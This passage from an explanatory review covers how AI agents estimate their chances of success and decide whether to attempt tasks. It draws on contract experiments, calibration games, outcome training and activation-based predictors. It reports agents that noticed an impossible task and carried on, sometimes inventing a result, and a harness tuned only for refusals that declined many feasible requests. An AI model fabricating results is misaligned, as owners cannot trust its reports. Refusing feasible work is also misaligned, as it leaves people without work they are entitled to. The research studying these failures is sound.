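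A newer model did much better at spotting the obstacle. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 computer tasks that it could not properly complete, and gave it a procedure for abandoning them. One task asked for eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 84% of the tasks but abandoned the task for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 41%.

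The gap between those figures resembles a choice error, because the agent often had the information it needed to stop. Some of the gap may come from the stricter scoring, since an agent that stopped but gave the wrong reason also failed. In cases where the agent saw the obstacle and carried on, another reminder that some tasks are impossible would have given it no new information.

Chen and colleagues then tried to close the gap by changing the agent's harness (the prompts and control code around the model). An automated search proposed changes and kept those that scored best. When the search rewarded only correct refusals, the share of correct responses rose from 45% to 94% on the tasks used to choose the harness.

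A similar search on customer-service tasks chose a harness that, on new tasks, handled 8 of 32 impossible requests correctly, no better than the original. It also completed only 9 of 32 possible requests, compared with 19 for the original. When the search also rewarded completed work, the chosen harness completed 19 possible requests and handled 10 impossible ones correctly. With a single run per task, the two extra refusals may be luck. The drop from 19 to 9 is less likely to be luck, and a test that counted only refusals would not have shown it.

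These studies also leave out most of the tasks an agent should decline. A repair can be possible but beyond this agent's ability, or too unlikely to succeed given the stakes. Nothing in such a task has to be missing or contradictory, so the agent has to know something about its own record to judge whether to attempt it.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested an outside-view prompt on an agent's decision to attempt a task. The contracts that Barkan and colleagues used would be a good basis for one, because the agent gives both an estimate and a decision. The researcher would offer the same jobs with different additions to the prompt:

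- nothing
- an instruction to recall the success rate of similar jobs
- the agent's true success rate on jobs of this kind
- an irrelevant percentage in the same place
- a warning that some of the jobs are beyond the agent, with no rate

The irrelevant percentage is included because a low number might lower the estimate regardless of what it refers to. The warning would show whether an agent needs the rate or only permission to decline.

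As described earlier, the experiment also needs repeated runs of every job, including those the agent declines, and separate conversations for the estimate and the offer. If a prompt lowers the estimates below the threshold and the agent still accepts the jobs, the remaining problem is a choice error.

Counting refusals won't show whether a prompt helps. Suppose an agent would succeed on 35 of 100 jobs and fail on 65, and that without any addition to the prompt it accepts them all. Two prompts each make it decline 40 jobs. One removes the same proportion of successes and failures, and the other removes mostly failures. A failure costs a dollar in both of the last two columns:

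| Effect of the prompt | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Profit if success pays $1 | Profit if success pays $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 65 | −$30 | $40 |
| Declines both kinds equally | 21 | 39 | −$18 | $24 |
| Declines mostly failures | 28 | 32 | −$4 | $52 |

Both prompts look useful at the lower reward. At the higher reward, the threshold falls to 0.25 and the average job is worth attempting, so refusing the same number of jobs costs the agent $16. The experiment therefore needs at least two sets of stakes, one that makes the average job worth declining and one that makes it worth accepting.

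It also needs more than 100 jobs, since the results for Gemini and Claude were unclear with 100 repairs. If each prompt gets a different set of jobs, about 400 per prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of ten percentage points in the acceptance rate. Offering the same jobs under every prompt would reduce that number, provided each offer starts a new conversation.

Another comparison should leave the prompt unchanged, apply the correction formula to the agent's ordinary estimates, and have code accept or decline each task. An owner who knows the success rate well enough to put it in a prompt already has part of what the formula needs. Prompting for the outside view is worthwhile only if the agent earns more with it than with the formula.

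## Showing agents the results of their past attempts

An outside-view prompt can state an agent's success rate only if somebody has calculated it. The owner could instead show the agent the results of its earlier jobs and let it draw its own conclusions. Barkan and colleagues designed their contract experiment mainly to test this approach.

### Nine contracts in a row

The researchers used two pools of short Python problems, 271 that every tested model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They listed all 512 (2⁹) possible orders in which nine jobs could be solvable or unsolvable, and filled each order with random problems from the two pools. Failing four jobs in a row therefore did not change a model's chance of getting a solvable one next. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built the sequences, so for those two models they replaced any job that no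 longer belonged in its pool.

A model that accepted a job wrote the code and then saw whether it passed the tests. Before each new decision, the model read all the earlier offers, decisions, code and results, along with its total profit so far.

Two of the models responded very differently:

| Over the nine contracts | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts accepted | fell to about half by the fifth | hardly changed |
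| Average estimate of success | fell somewhat | hardly changed |
| AUROC | did not improve | improved slightly |
| Profit per contract | rose | stayed near zero |

The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. More capable models tended to learn more from their results, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Several smaller models got worse at ranking the jobs. On the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above 50%, although only half the jobs were solvable.

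### How profit can rise without better discrimination

Suppose a model accepts a share h of the solvable jobs and a share f of the unsolvable ones. Since half the jobs are solvable, its expected profit per contract in dollars is

½(h − f)

Accepting every job or declining every job makes h and f equal, so a model couldn't benefit from learning only that half its jobs succeed. To benefit, it has to accept solvable jobs more often than unsolvable ones.

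Even a model that can do this earns very little while it accepts nearly every job. The table assumes an AUROC of 0.65 in every row, with the evidence for solvable and unsolvable jobs following two bell curves of equal width:

| Jobs accepted out of 100 | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| 100 | $0 |
| 95 | $2.60 |
| 80 | $7.40 |
| 50 | $10.70 |
| 20 | $7.40 |
| 0 | $0 |

Cutting acceptances from 95 to 50 quadruples the profit, even if the agent gets no better at distinguishing jobs it will complete from jobs it will fail. Something like this probably happened with Sonnet 3.5. Its estimates already ranked the jobs to some extent, and it began turning down the lowest-ranked ones. With perfect foresight it would have earned $50, so most of the possible profit still depends on better ranking.

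The value of the extra caution depends on the stakes. If success paid $3, accepting all 100 jobs would earn $100, while accepting only the best 50 would earn about $71. But when the average job loses money, just learning the base rate can be worth a lot, as it would have been for GPT-5.2-Codex on the hard software repairs. Barkan and colleagues' design leaves out this benefit because its average job breaks even.

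### What the record left out

The models saw results only for the jobs they accepted. Failures showed them which jobs they should have declined, but no results showed them which declined jobs they could have solved. These results can correct overconfidence but give an overcautious agent little reason to attempt more jobs.

The record also makes the jobs look easier than they are. In the example with an AUROC of 0.65, the model succeeds at about 61% of the jobs in the half it accepts. If it took that figure as its success rate, it would overestimate its chances on the next offer, which are 50%. This could explain some of the overestimation that remained at the ninth contract.

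The models didn't receive a numerical success rate either. They had to count their successes and failures themselves, because the total profit didn't show how many of each they had. A total of zero could mean one success and one failure, or four of each.

Eight results are also a small sample. Suppose an agent starts with an estimate of 80% and gives it as much weight as ten past cases. After four successes and four failures, the blending formula described earlier gives (8 + 4) / 18, or 67%. After a hundred results with the same success rate, it gives 53%. An agent could therefore respond sensibly to its record and still be too confident at the ninth contract. It is harder to justify GPT-4.1's estimates, which hardly changed.

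The instructions make it difficult to isolate the effect of showing models their results. Barkan and colleagues told the models to pay particular attention to any job they had accepted and failed, because "this indicates that you were overconfident". They gave this warning before the first contract, so it alone doesn't explain why Sonnet 3.5 was more cautious by the fifth. But they also reminded the models before each later offer to reflect on past successes and failures, and repeated reminders might increase caution even without any results to reflect on. A researcher could separate the two effects by running four versions of the experiment, giving models only the results, only the instructions, both, or neither.

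The choice of problems also limits the findings. Every model solved all the problems in one pool and failed all those in the other, so a model could rank the jobs by how hard they looked, with no information about its own strengths. Barkan and colleagues also switched off hidden reasoning, as they had for the single problems, and suggest repeating the experiment with longer tasks that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning.

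### A game that reports the success rate

In *Credence Calibration Game?*, Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025) gave models their success rate as a number. They adapted a 2012 game that, according to *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, was meant to train people to state confidence levels closer to their real success rates.

In the new version, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models answered two-choice questions and gave a confidence between 50% and 99%. After each answer, they saw their score, their accuracy and average confidence so far, and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." Fang and colleagues then added a summary of the game to the prompt and tested the models on other questions, including hard exam questions with up to ten choices (MMLU-Pro) and trivia questions with open answers (TriviaQA).

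Calibration error fell in every case. These are the results for the version of the game with the heavier penalties:

| Model | Test | Calibration error, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | MMLU-Pro | 0.62, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.55 |
| Llama 70B | MMLU-Pro | 0.60, 0.53 | 0.52, 0.59 |
| Qwen 7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.64, 0.51 | 0.56, 0.57 |
| Qwen 72B | MMLU-Pro | 0.52, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.61 |
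| Llama 8B | TriviaQA | 0.26, 0.20 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Llama 70B | TriviaQA | 0.18, 0.09 | 0.62, 0.65 |
| Qwen 7B | TriviaQA | 0.45, 0.34 | 0.68, 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | TriviaQA | 0.20, 0.15 | 0.66, 0.65 |

Fang and colleagues argue that the game rescales a model's confidence without changing how it ranks the questions. The AUROC figures don't quite fit this claim, since some rose by six or seven points and one fell by six. Accuracy also dropped slightly in six of the eight cases.

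The models probably weren't responding to the scores. In another version of the game, a wrong answer lost as many points as a right answer earned, from 26 points at 60% confidence to 99 points at 99%. A player who is 60% sure can expect 0.2 × 26 = 5.2 points for saying 60%, but 0.2 × 99 = 19.8 points for saying 99%. Although that version rewards exaggeration, it lowered calibration error by 5 to 13 points, about as much as the version with heavier penalties, in which a wrong answer at 99% loses 564 points and honesty is the best strategy.

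The models also don't seem to have learned much from the details of their record. Fang and colleagues compared games of five and fifty questions in four cases. The five-question games produced at least half as much improvement as the fifty-question games in every case, and in one case they produced more than the fifty-question games. Five answers provide very little information about a success rate, so much of the effect may be a general increase in caution.

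The game also supplied a base rate from the wrong reference class. In a sample game, Llama 8B got four of five questions right, with an average confidence of 86%. On MMLU-Pro, it was right about 30% of the time. If it had used its 80% accuracy in the game as its confidence on MMLU-Pro, it would still have been about 50 points too confident.

A revised version of the paper, titled *REHEARSE*, combines the game with step-by-step reasoning and adds newer models. OpenAI's o3-mini, which already reasons before it answers, gained little. Its calibration error on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.17 to 0.15 and its AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.66, and both changes are about as large as the variation between runs.

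### Training on final outcomes

Developers can also use past results to train the model, so that the lesson doesn't have to be in the prompt. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a small Qwen agent doing simulated household tasks stated at each step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. Once the attempt was over, each stated chance c earned a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance is 0.2, an agent that states 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, while stating 0.5 earns 0.75 and stating 0.9 earns 0.35. The agent therefore does best by stating the true chance. It made six attempts at each of four tasks per round, for 120 rounds. It couldn't decline any of them, so its record didn't have the gaps that the contract experiment left.

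Under the study's four variants of this reward, average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. According to the paper, much of this change comes from learning the base rate. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts ran longer, so only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful ones.

Knowing the base rate would have been enough to achieve most of the improvement in Brier score on the first three steps. The untrained agent scored 0.229, and the trained agents scored between 0.137 and 0.157. A forecaster who predicted the 20% success rate at every step would have scored 0.161.

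Training also improved the ranking. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. At the first step, which is closest to the decision whether to attempt a task, it rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. At that point the agent had chosen an action but hadn't seen the result. In a separate check before training, with the randomness in its answers turned off, the agent stated exactly 50% at this step on all 64 tasks.

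But an owner who could wait three steps would gain almost nothing from the training. If the owner kept only the half of tasks with the highest early confidence, 36% of attempts succeeded without training and 35% to 36% with it. Training seems mainly to have made the agent's existing ranking of tasks available sooner, which is useful when even the first few steps are expensive or hard to undo.

These results come from small models and one training run per variant. The confidence an agent learns in training can also go out of date, like any other base rate. If developers later make the agent better at the tasks, they will have to retrain its confidence.

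### Predictors that read internal activity

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can also predict success without using the model's stated estimates. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded the internal activity of three small coding models at the end of every action on 200 command-line tasks, 1,014 database tasks and 971 Python tasks. They averaged this activity over each attempt and reduced it to 64 numbers. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict success from those numbers and tested it on attempts it hadn't seen.

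They compared this with three other predictors across the nine combinations of model and task type:

| What the predictor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities the model gave to its own words | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| How the attempt unfolded, judged from its outputs | 0.58 to 0.80 |
| How internal activity changed from step to step | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Internal activity at each action | 0.65 to 0.84 |

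The predictor based on internal activity at each action ranked attempts best in eight of the nine combinations. For one model's Python tasks, the predictor based on word probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52, because it had learned the base rate and almost nothing about which attempts would succeed. The predictor based on activity at each action had a larger calibration error on those tasks (0.04) but an AUROC of 0.78.

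Mammen and colleagues didn't include the agents' own stated estimates in the comparison, so the results don't show whether reading internal activity works better than asking the agents. The predictor also averages this activity over a finished attempt, so it could help a company decide whether to install the login patch, but only after the agent has done the work.

The predictor also needs feedback, because somebody has to label past attempts as successes or failures before it can learn from them. But the agent never reads those labels, so it can't ignore them or explain them away.

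### Business owners who saw their own errors

People can get accurate feedback every month and remain just as optimistic. In *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022) followed about 1,000 business owners in Utah for 13 months. Each month the owners reported their revenue and forecast its growth over the next four weeks. In the control group, the median forecast was 5 percentage points too high, which compounds to almost 80% over a year. Among owners whose firms were at least seven years old, the median error was still 4 points.

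When the researchers asked owners in the control group how large their last error had been, the median answer was zero, so forgetting could explain why they didn't learn. To test this, the researchers showed each owner in another group their last forecast, their actual growth and the difference, then asked them to explain the difference and make a new forecast.

The reminders did not reduce overestimation. Yang and colleagues think the owners made excuses for their errors instead of forgetting them. They looked for owners who blamed outside causes for a shortfall in a month when the typical firm in their industry had beaten its own forecast. Owners who did this overestimated more, but only in the groups that saw their errors. Only about 3% of the control group's answers met this strict definition, so it picks up extreme cases and can't measure how common excuses were.

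A third group got the reminders and also wrote down theories about their business and ways to test them. Overall, this exercise raised overestimation by about 2.3 points, though the effect faded over the year. But Yang and colleagues report that owners who put relatively more effort into testing than into theory reduced their overestimation by 2.25 points for each standard deviation of extra effort. That reduction is almost 60% of the median error over the whole study.

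That last result is weak. The researchers measured effort by how much the owners wrote, and used the random offer of the exercise to estimate the effect of that effort. Most of the exercise was about theory, so the offer could easily have made owners write more about theory relative to testing. If it did, the method would make the exercise's harmful effect look like a benefit of testing. The numbers are consistent with this, since 2.25 is close to the 2.3 points by which the exercise raised overestimation. The finding that reminders alone didn't help is more direct, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

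The comparison with AI agents has limits. The forecasts were mostly the owners' business targets, which some may have set high to motivate themselves. GPT-4.1 also couldn't have forgotten its failures, because they were in the text it read before each decision. It may have explained them away as the owners did, but nobody asked it why it had failed. A researcher could add that question to the contract experiment and check whether models that attribute their failures to an unclear task or an unfair test lower their estimates less than other models do.

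### Matching the remedy to the fault

Showing an agent its past results is the right way to correct a mistaken estimate, such as a 75% chance of success for repairs that succeed 35% of the time. An agent that already estimates 35% and attempts the repairs anyway learns nothing new from another failure. Its mistake is in deciding to attempt them, and correcting that requires a threshold applied from outside the agent, as in RiskEval.

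The results of past attempts can go to the agent or to whoever corrects its estimates. Sonnet 3.5 made good use of them and GPT-4.1 didn't, so an owner can't count on an agent to learn from its record. The correction formula uses the same record but doesn't depend on how the agent interprets it.

An agent's success estimates have to be corrected before they are compared with a threshold. By the ninth contract, Sonnet 3.5 was declining about half its jobs while its average estimate was still above 50%, so it was turning down some jobs it had rated more likely than not to succeed. Code that compared the uncorrected estimates with 0.5 would probably have accepted more jobs than Sonnet did and lost some of the profit Sonnet had gained.

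The record should also include some jobs that the agent would decline. In the example with an AUROC of 0.65, the agent could solve about 39% of the jobs in the half it declines. It is right to decline them on the dollar contract, but if success paid $3, they would earn an average of 57 cents each. The owner could discover this only by having the agent attempt some of them, perhaps on a copy of the service.
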